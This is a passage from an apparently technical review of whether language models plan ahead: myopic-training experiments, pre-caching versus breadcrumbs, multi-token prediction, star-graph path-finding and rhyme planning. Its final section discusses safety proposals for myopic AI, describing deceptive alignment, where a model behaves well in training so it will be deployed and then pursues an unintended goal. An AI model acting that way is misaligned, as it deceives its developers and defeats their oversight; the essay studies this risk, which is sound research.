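The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, the difference between 3.40 and 3.28. This means that the myopic model gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower, on a geometric average. Losing access to earlier positions altogether raised the loss by 2.05, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the past, even though nothing in its training had encouraged it to leave useful information at those positions. This is the main evidence for breadcrumbs.

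The estimated local bonus is the difference between 3.28 and 3.26, which suggests that the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. It could still have prepared a fair amount if its hidden states had room, as the example with two stored numbers showed.

The losses at individual positions fit this account. On text from books, the myopic model had a lower loss than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there was little earlier text to draw on. It soon fell behind, as expected if it lacked information that the ordinary model had stored earlier. Over the whole sample, the myopic model's loss was 4.77 and the ordinary model's was 4.67.

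Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain more than pre-caching does in small language models. That conclusion is reasonable for the average token, but it is weak evidence about rhymes, because few passages contain couplets and even a large benefit from preparing rhymes would hardly change the average loss. The passages were also at most 64 tokens long, so the study could not test for preparation over longer distances.

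### Does the gap grow in larger models?

To study the effect of size, Wu and colleagues used eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained an ordinary and a myopic version of each on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile. The gap in loss between the two versions grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards, and the researchers concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

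Unlike the GPT-2 models, these started from pretrained checkpoints, because there was too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. This makes the gap harder to interpret. The myopic versions may have kept some of the preparation learned in ordinary pretraining, which would make the gap too small. But larger models may also depend on more circuits that use prepared information. Myopic training could damage these circuits without enough data to develop good replacements, which would make the gap too large. The result is therefore good evidence that removing the cross-position terms does more harm to larger pretrained models, but weaker evidence about models trained without those terms from the start.

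More recently, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on longer texts, but without myopic training, in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. They start from the same double sum and suggest that predicting the next token and storing information for later ones interfere with each other when both use the same hidden state.

In this design, an extra token follows every real one, and the model makes its prediction there. Later positions can always attend to the hidden states of real tokens, but to those of extra tokens only within a window of 64. The real tokens therefore specialise in storing information and the extra ones in prediction.

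The extra tokens also give the model more computation, which alone could improve its predictions. One control therefore had as many extra tokens but used them for both prediction and long-term storage. Monea and colleagues trained each version on 20 billion tokens, with texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The table shows how much lower the loss was when the two roles were separate.

| Parameters | Compared with an ordinary transformer | Compared with the control |
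|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.068 | 0.020 |

Monea and colleagues emphasise that the advantage over an ordinary transformer grows with model size, but the advantage over the control stays at about 0.02. The growth therefore seems to come from the extra computation, not from separating the two roles. The two roles do compete in these models, but there is little sign that they compete more as models grow. The 0.02 advantage is about as large as the local myopia bonus in GPT-2, although the two figures measure different things.

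The study does provide evidence that later losses shape what models store. At real tokens, the gradient from losses up to 512 tokens ahead, relative to the gradient from the immediate prediction, was larger than in an ordinary transformer. The models also relied on what they had stored. Blocking their access to real tokens more than 64 positions back hurt their predictions 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the control's.

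### Features that appear because positions share weights

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) give another explanation, besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, for how a feature could arise before the model needs it. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, they call it circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature because that helps predict the next token in one place, it may also compute it in places where the feature has no immediate use.

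Suppose a model learns to activate "-ight" features near the end of a line, where they help to predict "night". The same weights might then activate those features at the newline, even if no later position has ever used them from there. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, because all positions still share the same weights.

Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each source contributed to the features of a small transformer trained on random games of Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so representing them doesn't help the model predict the next move. For these squares, the contribution from the immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching contributed between 0.6 and 3.1 on their scale (a 95% interval), and circuit sharing between 2.9 and 9.9. Circuit sharing was probably the more important source in that model.

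Circuit sharing can't always replace pre-caching. In one artificial task, the first half of a sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. A two-layer model solves this by marking each token that follows an "A" as it reads, although the mark doesn't help it predict the next random token. The myopic models never learned the task, with or without shared weights.

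Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on 64-token extracts from children's stories. The myopic models reached a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both, so simple syntax doesn't seem to require pre-caching.

That difference of 0.76 is far larger than the 0.12 for GPT-2. The two groups used different models and texts, but they also seem to have blocked different parts of the gradient. Attention has weights that convert an earlier hidden state into the form used at later positions. Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient from later losses only at the hidden state itself, so those losses could still train the weights. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the conversion, which would keep later losses from training the weights too. Their myopic models may therefore have had trouble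 learning to use information from earlier positions as well as to prepare for later ones, so the 0.76 probably overstates the importance of preparation.

### Is readable lookahead mostly breadcrumbs?

Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 2B. Retraining it would have been too expensive, so they removed features one at a time from the finished model. For each feature, they divided the resulting change in all later predictions by the change in the immediate one. A high ratio suggests a pre-cached feature.

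They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from the model's hidden states, as Pal and colleagues did with GPT-J. The maps tended to rely on features with low ratios. If pre-caching were responsible for the lookahead, they should have relied most on features with high ratios. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that lookahead in language models doesn't come from implicit planning.

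The result supports the breadcrumbs explanation of why probes can read upcoming words in ordinary text. It is much weaker evidence against planning in general, because the maps don't show what the model uses. Gemma 2 2B also improvised when Nainani and colleagues gave it the carrot couplet, so it may have few rhyme plans to find. The high-ratio features are also somewhat relevant to planning, because many of them respond to code or other formally structured text, where an early choice can constrain what comes much later.

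### When the next word depends on a later one

In backward planning, the model uses a representation of a later word to choose the words leading up to it. That representation therefore helps with the next token, which a pre-cached feature by definition does not. Hanna and Ameisen point out that earlier work sometimes looked only for representations with no immediate use.

When the next words are "an accountant", the loss on predicting "an" is enough to reward a model for already representing "accountant", without any cross-position terms. Myopic training should therefore still be able to teach a model to match articles to nouns it hasn't written yet, so a small myopia gap isn't evidence against this kind of lookahead.

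The same is partly true of couplets. Poets choose the words in a line partly to set up the rhyme, so guessing the rhyme helps a model predict the next word. The benefit is probably small at the start of the line, where many openings would suit any rhyme, and greatest near the end. This fits the evidence that Qwen-3 models prepare for the rhyme mostly in the last few words.

Storing the rhyme at the newline, as Gemma 3 27B does, is a better candidate for pre-caching, because the next token there is the first word of the second line, which seldom depends much on the rhyme. But shared weights could also produce rhyme features at the newline, and the model could then learn to use them at later positions. Continuing to train Gemma 3 27B with the cross-position terms removed would help distinguish these explanations. If patching the newline stopped changing the rhyme while the model could still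 rhyme, that would suggest pre-caching had kept the rhyme stored at the newline.

Pre-caching doesn't always involve planning. In the sine task, the model stores a value that may be useful later, but it hasn't chosen any future output.

### Why larger models look further ahead

Larger models generally showed more planning in the experiments on rhymes and articles. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is because backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent a later word and also learn how to work back from it, and how it works back differs from task to task. In Qwen-3, choosing "an" before "accountant" and preparing for a rhyme involve different mechanisms. Models may therefore learn to plan only after they have run out of simpler ways to lower their loss. They would also learn each kind of planning separately, starting with the kinds that lower the loss most.

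A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a model might learn to plan only after it has learned more common patterns. Suppose it gives the correct next word, "an", a probability of 10% without planning and 90% with it. Planning would lower the loss on that token by ln 9, or about 2.2. If such a token occurs once in every thousand, the average loss falls by only 0.002. A small model could probably reduce its loss more by using its weights for other patterns. A large model that has already learned those patterns may have capacity left for planning.

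Size could also help because larger models usually have more layers and larger hidden states. With more layers, more remain for later positions to use once a representation has formed. Larger hidden states can hold a planned word without displacing information needed for the next prediction.

The experiments show that several measures of planning rise with model size, but not why. Comparing finished models can't reveal whether planning was hard to learn or came late in training. To find out, researchers would have to test one model at many points during training and see whether backward planning appeared after simpler skills.

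In small story models studied by Rofin and colleagues, one feature tracked how far into the original story an extract began. Pre-caching started to influence that feature only partway through training, perhaps because the model was then developing a circuit that used it. This is weak evidence that some preparation comes late in training, but the feature isn't a plan for a later word.

### Would training on a model's own output add pressure to plan?

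Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that teacher forcing, which always gives the model the true earlier tokens, weakens the incentive to plan during next-token training. If the model fails to predict "an" in "an accountant", it is penalized for that error once. The training text then supplies "an", and "accountant" becomes easy to predict. They draw on research in which models trained this way failed to learn path-finding.

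In a couplet, teacher forcing also hides the consequences of poor preparation. By the time the model has to predict the rhyme, the poet has already written a line that leads to it, so the model never has to finish a line of its own that has left no sensible rhyme available. Training still rewards some planning, because guessing the rhyme early helps the model predict the poet's words leading up to it.

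Unlike next-word training, reinforcement learning scores a whole answer written by the model, then makes similar answers more or less likely depending on the score. If the score depends on the rhyme, a poor choice early in the line can lower the whole couplet's score. Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that models trained on their own output may face more pressure to plan, but they don't test this hypothesis.

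The higher planning scores that Maar and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models don't test it either. Even if those scores reflect more than better rhyming, developers often combine reinforcement learning with training on example answers, which uses teacher forcing as the original training does. Comparing base and tuned versions therefore can't show which kind of training raised the scores.

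More pressure to produce good endings wouldn't necessarily lead to latent planning. A model could also raise its score by writing out a list of rhymes first, or by using stock phrases that make rhyming easy. To test whether it does lead to planning, researchers could train one copy of a base model on example couplets and another by reinforcement learning on its own couplets, until both rhymed equally often. They could then change the rhyme represented at the end of the first line and compare how well each copy's second line led to the new rhyme.

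## Does training on several future words at once strengthen planning?

Teacher forcing gives a model the true earlier tokens during training. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple task on which this seems to prevent planning altogether, not just weaken the incentive to plan. They suggest training models to predict several tokens ahead, and the developers of many large open models now do a version of this.

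People credit this kind of training with faster generation, better benchmark scores and stronger planning. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### A path-finding task that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned that teacher forcing can stop a next-token model from learning the right prediction at all. They are less concerned by the common objection that such a model's errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens, but they reply that it may still have learned a good plan, and that a separate program could check its output and backtrack.

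Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from one starting point. The model reads a shuffled list of links, the start and the goal, then writes the path. Suppose the links are

4→9, 7→2, 2→5, 7→4, 9→1, 5→8

with 7 as the start and 1 as the goal. The answer is 7, 4, 9, 1. It is easy to find by working backwards, since only 9 leads to 1, only 4 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 4. Going forwards, the model has to choose between 4 and 2 at the first step, and it can't tell which is right without following the paths.

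Teacher forcing splits the answer into three predictions:

| The model reads the graph and | It must predict | What it needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Work out which path reaches the goal |
| 7, 4 | 9 | Find the link that starts at 4 |
| 7, 4, 9 | 1 | Find the link that starts at 9 |

The last two predictions require only a lookup, because the training text supplies the right first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, the loss on those tokens is close to zero, so training on them barely changes the earlier computations.

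Only the loss on the first step still trains the model to find the path. Learning from that loss alone is hard because partial progress doesn't lower it. If the model has to combine three operations, each with ten candidates, only one of the 1,000 combinations may give the right answer. A model that guesses between 4 and 2 for the first step has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on that token and gets half of the paths right.

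Experiments by Bachmann and Nagarajan fit this account. They trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent network Mamba on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random, which gives about 20% accuracy when there are five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

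Reversing the answer, so that the model wrote the path from goal to start, made the task easy even for models trained from scratch. The researchers also tried "teacherless" training, in which meaningless filler tokens replace the true answer in the model's input, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On most graphs the models could not fit even the training data, but on some of the easier ones they learned to solve new graphs. They learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that they were working backwards.

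*The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a model also solved the task after training that did not tie it to left-to-right prediction, so predicting several tokens in advance isn't the only remedy.

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to write endings that follow from the backstory, but not to plan the backstory in advance. Their graph task is unusually hard to learn, because the first step depends on a chain of hidden steps that must all be right. Choosing "an" before "accountant" is easier to learn, since even a rough idea of the noun improves the prediction.

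### Predicting several tokens from one position

Multi-token prediction adds later tokens to the training objective. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, use the loss

*L*(*n*) = −Σ Σ log *P*(*x*(*t* + *i*) | *x*(1), …, *x*(*t*)), summed over positions *t* and *i* = 1 to *n*

where *x*(*t*) is the token at position *t*. With *n* = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. With *n* = 2, a model that has read the graph and the start, 7, must predict both 4 and 9. It can't find 9 by looking up the link from 4, because it hasn't been given 4, so both losses now reward working out the path.

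Gloeckle and colleagues also explain the effect in terms of information. Let *X* be the next token, *Y* the one after it, *H* the uncertainty about a token and *I* the information the two tokens share. Then

*H*(*X*) = *H*(*X* | *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Y*)

*H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) = *H*(*X* | *Y*) + 2*I*(*X*; *Y*) + *H*(*Y* | *X*)

The last term comes up again at the next position, so they set it aside. The remaining terms differ from next-token training only in counting the shared information twice. In the earlier example about financial records, "an" had an invented probability of 60%. That gives 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the article, and knowing the noun would remove all of it. Two-token training counts those 0.97 bits twice, which should strengthen the pressure to anticipate the noun. But this argument is about the objective and doesn't show what a trained model will do.

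### Parallel heads and sequential modules

Gloeckle and colleagues use a shared stack of layers, the trunk, followed by *n* output heads. Each head is an extra transformer layer that predicts the token at one distance. The heads work in parallel, so none of them receives the others' predictions. After "She moved to", the first head might predict "New" and the second "Angeles". The model uses only the next-token head to generate text in the usual way, and the other heads are discarded.

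The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a sequential design instead. Each extra module combines the previous module's hidden state with the embedding of the true next token, then predicts the token after that. To predict "York", for example, the module uses the embedding of "New" as well as the earlier hidden state. The developers average the losses of the extra modules, multiply the average by a weight *λ*, and add the result to the next-token loss.

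The sequential design keeps the predictions consistent but restores some of the help that teacher forcing gives. On the star graph, a module that reads the true node 4 could find 9 by looking up the link. The design may therefore train the trunk less strongly to work out later tokens by itself.

Neither design usually looks far ahead. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3 was trained to predict only one additional token, and the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) gives four or five tokens as the typical limit. The rhymes in Ma and Rui's couplets are typically further than that from the newline. Most of these objectives therefore wouldn't directly reward a model for predicting the rhyme from the newline, though a noun that comes straight after its article is well within their range.

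### Faster generation

The extra heads or modules can speed up text generation through speculative decoding. They propose several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch with what it would have generated itself and discards the rest.

A seven-billion-parameter model from Gloeckle and colleagues accepted an average of 2.5 out of 3 proposed tokens on code, and generated code three times as fast and ordinary text 2.7 times as fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 accepts 80% to 90% of the extra tokens its module proposes, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

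These rates don't measure how often a model has planned a word. Many tokens are easy to guess, and DeepSeek's module also reads the token in between, as the best decoders in Pal and colleagues' experiments did.

Models trained to predict only the next token can also propose several tokens at once. Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, observe that ordinary models contain a lot of information about later tokens. They add mask tokens to the input and fine-tune the model to predict later tokens at those positions, while preserving its next-token predictions. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) gets proposals from mask tokens without changing the model's weights.

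*On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) reports that next-token models get better at predicting several tokens at once as they grow. It attributes this to larger models having fewer likely continuations. If a model is almost certain of the next token, it has few alternatives to account for when predicting the one after it. That would make its multi-token predictions more accurate without any planning.

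### Benchmark scores

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code. They kept parameter counts equal by removing a layer from the trunk for every extra head. The smaller models did worse with multi-token prediction and the larger ones did better. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of programming exercises.

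The results for seven-billion-parameter models were less uniform. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. APPS is a harder set of exercises, and the researchers used its introductory level.

| Benchmark | Next token, 200 billion training tokens | Four tokens, 200 billion | Next token, 1 trillion | Four tokens, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 30.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 43.1 |
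| HumanEval | 22.8 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 31.6 |
| APPS | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

Predicting more tokens didn't always help. With eight, the MBPP score after 200 billion training tokens fell back to 30.7%. Models that read text one byte at a time gained the most: predicting eight bytes instead of one raised their MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%. Most single bytes are easy to predict from the few before them, so an ordinary byte-level model learns little about the text as a whole from each one.

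The gains on natural language were smaller. On six standard benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, the two-token model matched the next-token model and the four-token model scored slightly lower. Both wrote better summaries than the next-token model, but the advantage shrank with more training data. On school mathematics problems, the two-token model did better than the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but worse after 500 billion.

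Later studies have also found drops in performance, especially in smaller models. The team behind the Korean language model *KORMo* (2025) tried DeepSeek's objective on small models and dropped it because next-token training worked better. DeepSeek's own developers say the objective improved their model, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that their comparison doesn't address the extra training time.

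Multi-token prediction can make a model faster while lowering its quality. *AdaMTP* (2026) compares it with next-token training on existing models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Standard multi-token prediction made all three between 1.4 and 2.4 times as fast, but their average benchmark scores were lower than with next-token training.

One possible reason is that the objective is too demanding. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained a small model with 16 heads and found that the loss rose with each additional token of distance. The paper proposes training models to predict the order of upcoming tokens rather than their exact positions. This might suit rhymes better, since their exact position varies.

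Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, offers another explanation. Let *p* be an extra head's prediction of a later token, *q* the model's own prediction once it has read the tokens in between, and *x* the token that actually comes. The head's error splits exactly into two parts:

*p* − *x* = (*p* − *q*) + (*q* − *x*)

The first part moves the head's predictions towards what the model itself will predict later. The second includes the randomness of the text, which training cannot remove. Teoh finds that the second part is very noisy and interferes with learning, and that this gets worse as models get larger. Keeping it out of the trunk's training gave lower next-token error, faster generation and higher benchmark accuracy in models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

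Despite these problems, the objective is now common. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) adds MiMo, LongCat and Qwen3-Next. Developers could be using it for its speed alone, so its popularity isn't evidence that it improves planning.

### Tasks that require a plan

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returned to the star graph using parallel heads. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of how much training data they had, while models trained to predict two tokens reached 100% with half a million examples. The second token was well short of the goal, so the training objective can help a model find a path without reaching its end.

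Removing the lookup shortcut doesn't fully explain the advantage of multi-token training. Huang and colleagues also used tree-shaped graphs that branch at every step, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token models began to learn this task, but multi-token models still did better in most settings, especially with limited data or few parameters.

Countdown is a more realistic test. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, for example making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. One solution is 97 − 40 = 57, then 14 − 11 = 3, then 57 ÷ 3 = 19. Starting with 40 + 11 = 51 would make the target unreachable, so the first step has to suit the later ones.

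In Huang and colleagues' experiments, next-token training gave 60.3% accuracy on Countdown, two-token training 60.4% and seven-token training 64.9%. The difference was much larger on a logic task where the model had to assign true or false to seven variables to satisfy 45 conditions. Accuracy there rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 28.2% with two tokens and 87.5% with seven. The models were small, and each was trained only on its task.

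Czinczoll and colleagues found larger gains on Countdown. Next-token training scored 46.4%, while parallel heads scored 51.4% with a range of four tokens and 58.1% with a range of eight. DeepSeek's sequential design scored only 47.8% at its shortest range but about 55% at longer ones. Models with multi-token training also more often chose early steps that left the target within reach, as one would expect if they planned better. Despite these gains, both designs lowered average scores on general language benchmarks.

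Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, studied more open-ended tasks. Some required the model to find new connections in an abstract network of facts, as in wordplay, and others required it to construct new patterns. The researchers report that next-token training led to too much memorisation and that two multi-token approaches, teacherless training and diffusion models, produced more diverse and original answers. Diffusion models build up a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The results therefore don't show that adding a few prediction heads would have the same effect.

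Stronger planning could explain the better answers on all these tasks, but so could other improvements. Gloeckle and colleagues replaced the characters' names in children's stories with invented two-token names, then tested whether small models could supply the second token of a name that had already appeared. Training models to predict two tokens at once greatly helped those with 30 million parameters or fewer. The task only requires copying from earlier text, so multi-token prediction can help a model move information between positions without making it plan.

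### What changes inside the model

Huang and colleagues looked inside models that differed only in their training objective. In their smallest example, the input is

3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6, 0, 3

The first eight numbers are four links: 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The goal, 0, comes next, followed by the start, 3. The path is 3, 6, 0, so the model must predict 6. A simplified two-layer transformer trained to predict two tokens does so as follows:

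- In the first layer, the last position reads the token just before it, which is the goal, 0. The position of 0 in the link 6→0 likewise reads 6.
- In the second layer, the last position finds the 0 in that link and copies the 6 stored there.

The extra prediction makes the first step easy to learn. The token two places ahead is the goal, which always comes just before the start in the input, so the extra loss directly trains the first layer to read the preceding token. In next-token training, the first layer can learn only through the second layer, which initially attends to every position equally. Because the right answer is never the token just before the start, next-token training pushes the first layer away from the position it needs to read.

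The proof applies to a heavily simplified model and depends on where the goal appears. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary training to handle paths this short, so the simplification may partly explain the failure. But Huang and colleagues saw a similar contrast in an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, on graphs with five paths. The next-token model attended mainly to the start and solved 20% of new graphs, no better than guessing. The three-token model attended heavily to the goal and solved all of them.

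This comes closest to demonstrating that multi-token training produces backward planning. However, the evidence from the larger model consists of attention patterns, with no intervention to show that they determine the first step. The goal is also in the prompt, whereas a model writing a couplet has to come up with "night" itself.

The most direct comparison in language models comes from Czinczoll and colleagues, who trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters on different objectives, then fitted linear probes to their last-layer hidden states. Multi-token training generally made later tokens easier to predict from those states and the next token harder. The trade-off was much better with LightMTP, their own method, which trains the model to predict its own future hidden states instead of exact tokens. Some of the other multi-token models were trained on 12% to 21% more text than the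 next-token models, so the objective was not the only difference.

Training a model to predict several future words at once almost guarantees better probe accuracy, because an extra prediction head is itself much like a probe. Probing the last layer is a further problem, because later positions can't attend to that layer's output. A word that a probe finds there could serve as a stored plan only if an earlier layer also represented it.

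Some evidence suggests that multi-token training changes the trunk in useful ways. Gloeckle and colleagues took a model trained to predict four tokens, removed its extra heads and fine-tuned it on difficult programming problems with the ordinary next-token objective. The resulting model did better than one trained on the next token throughout, so the benefit didn't depend on keeping the heads. But the trunk might just contain more useful information about code, without being any better at planning.

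Multi-token training might strengthen forward planning more than backward planning. The extra loss rewards a model for having information about "accountant" at "is", but only the next-token loss directly rewards using that information to choose "an". Having the noun available earlier could make the link between noun and article easier to learn, or the two predictions could compete for space in the hidden state.

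### An experiment that would decide it

No published study appears to have used patching or steering to compare language models that differ only in whether they were trained to predict several future words at once. Comparing existing models wouldn't isolate the effect of this training. Qwen3-Next and the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, for instance, also differ in other ways.

A fair test would train several models from the same starting weights on the same text in the same order. One would predict only the next token, and others would predict two, four, eight or sixteen tokens. A control model would have extra heads that predict tokens it has already read, which would add training without rewarding lookahead. The models would probably need at least seven billion parameters, since smaller ones often fail the tests of planning even when they can rhyme. Gloeckle and colleagues'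 seven-billion-parameter models, trained on natural language to predict one, two or four tokens, would be a reasonable starting point.

The researchers would remove the extra heads and then run two tests. For articles, they would suppress the noun features, as Hanna and Ameisen did, and measure how much less likely each model became to write "an". For couplets, they would run the test suggested earlier for Gemma 3 27B, patching a new rhyme into the newline and then having the model refill the last word without the first line. They would use only couplets that all the models normally rhyme, so that better rhyming isn't mistaken for better planning.

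If multi-token training only makes later words easier for probes to decode, probe accuracy should improve while the interventions have the same effects as before. If it strengthens forward planning, patching the newline should change the rhyme more often. If it also strengthens backward planning, the refilled word should take the new rhyme more often too. Varying the number of predicted tokens would show whether the effect on couplets appears only when the objective reaches from the newline to the rhyme, or whether looking one token further is enough, as it is on the star graph.

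## What does lookahead mean for proposals to build short-sighted AI?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AI that is deliberately short-sighted, or "myopic", meaning that it optimises only its present step or episode. Next-token training seemed a natural way to get this property, because it scores a model on one token at a time. A model that represents "rabbit" before it starts the line looks like a counterexample to the idea that this training produces myopia. But researchers have used "myopia" for several properties, and whether the model is a counterexample depends on which one is meant.

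### Why a short-sighted system might be safer

The main worry behind these proposals is deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a goal that its developers didn't intend. It behaves well in training only so that they will deploy it, then pursues that goal once deployed.

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), proposes treating very capable language models purely as predictors in order to use them safely. The predictor must be myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that deceptive alignment requires non-myopia, because deception now is only worthwhile to a model that cares about some future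 gain.

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses the example of a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode (one run of a task) but takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode presses the button. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptive model would.

Myopia alone doesn't make a system safe. A system with a one-second horizon could still do a lot of damage in that second. Its goal also matters, since an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button.

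An agent that cares only about the present may also have indirect reasons not to press the button. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers one that expects its earlier selves to reason exactly as it does. It can assume that its predecessor made the same choice, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9 points if it presses and 0 if it doesn't. Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose that pressing takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth step. An agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being one of them expects to lose by pressing. Both arguments assume a system that reasons about copies of itself, which is far beyond anything in the rhyme experiments.

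### Four properties called myopia

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) separates three ways a model can be myopic: it may not think about the future, not value the accuracy of its later predictions, or not consider the consequences of its choices. A slightly different division helps in judging what rhyme planning shows.

| Property | What it means | Does rhyme planning refute it? |
|---|---|---|
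| Per-token loss | Training scores each next-token prediction separately | No |
| Per-token computation | Everything the model computes at a position serves only the next token | Yes, in models that store the rhyme early and use it later |
| Indifference to later tokens | The model doesn't choose a word in order to make the rest of the text easier or better | Not by itself |
| Indifference to the world | The model doesn't choose a word for its effects outside the text | No |

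The training formula defines the loss per token, and no behaviour of the trained model can contradict that. But a per-token loss doesn't guarantee that the model computes only what it needs to predict the next token, because losses on later tokens also shape earlier hidden states through attention.

### Computation that serves only the next token

Models such as Gemma 3 27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku provide the best evidence that computation at one token can do more than help predict the next. They use a rhyme stored at the newline, where the next token is the first word of the second line, and the rhyme seldom helps to predict that word.

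Representing "accountant" helps a model predict "an", so the experiments on choosing between "a" and "an" don't count against per-token computation. Qwen-3's couplets are only weak evidence against it, since the model mostly looks back at earlier text for the rhyme.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that has just processed "The Eiffel Tower". The model starts to retrieve facts about the tower, including its location, although the next token is almost certainly "is". This is weaker evidence than the newline results. The same facts would help whenever the next words were "in Paris", and a model that uses the same weights at every position may retrieve them even when they don't help predict the next token.

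Wu and colleagues define a myopic model more formally. Its weights *θ̃* satisfy

*θ̃* ∈ argmin over *θ* of Σ *ℓ*(*i*)(*θ̃*, …, *θ̃*, *θ*)

where *ℓ*(*i*) is the loss at position *i*. The last argument is the set of weights that the model uses at position *i* itself, and the others are the weights it used at earlier positions. A model meets this condition if no other weights would improve its present predictions, given the hidden states already in place.

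The definition excludes sacrificing accuracy on the next token for the sake of later ones, but it allows preparation that doesn't reduce that accuracy. If Gemma 3 27B has room to store a rhyme at the newline without making its next prediction worse, it could still count as myopic. The rhyme experiments show that some models prepare, but they don't measure how much, if at all, this reduces accuracy on the next token.

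### Choosing words for the sake of later ones

When Haiku writes "like" because "rabbit" is coming, it seems to choose a word for the sake of a later one. But poets choose words this way, so a model that predicts poets accurately has to do something similar. If it gives each possible rhyme *r* a probability P(*r*), its best prediction for the next word *w* is

P(*w*) = Σ P(*w* | *r*) P(*r*), summed over the possible rhymes

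A "rabbit" feature that makes "like" more probable could be part of this calculation. The model would use its prediction of the line's ending as evidence about the next word, without selecting that word to make the line end well.

A model that cared about later tokens would depart from this formula. Suppose that half the couplets in the training text use an opening after which the rhyme is always "night". The other half use an opening after which four rhymes are equally common. A pure predictor gives each opening 50%, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that preferred easy endings might give the first opening 90%. Its average loss on that token would be

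−½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1 ≈ 1.20

A model that favoured an opening because it made the later rhyme easier to predict would predict the opening less accurately and gain nothing in return. During training, the text continues with the poet's opening whichever one the model favoured, so the average loss on the rhyme doesn't change. Next-token training therefore penalises this kind of steering.

A comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses a toy model to show how training can reward preparation in hidden states without rewarding it in outputs. One component builds a representation of the input. Two predictors use that representation to produce a first and a second answer, and the second predictor also receives the true first answer. If the answers are the tenth and eleventh Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89, the first predictor could help the second by encoding the ninth number, 34, in its decimals.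 It would output 55.0000000000034, and the second predictor would only have to add 55 and 34. Training would remove the extra digits because they make the first answer less accurate and the second predictor never receives them. But training would still shape the shared representation to help with both predictions.

In a language model, the hidden states correspond to the shared representation and the tokens to the answers. A model that stores "-ight" at the newline is preparing for the rhyme in its hidden states. Choosing an unusual opening to make the rhyme easier would be like adding the decimals.

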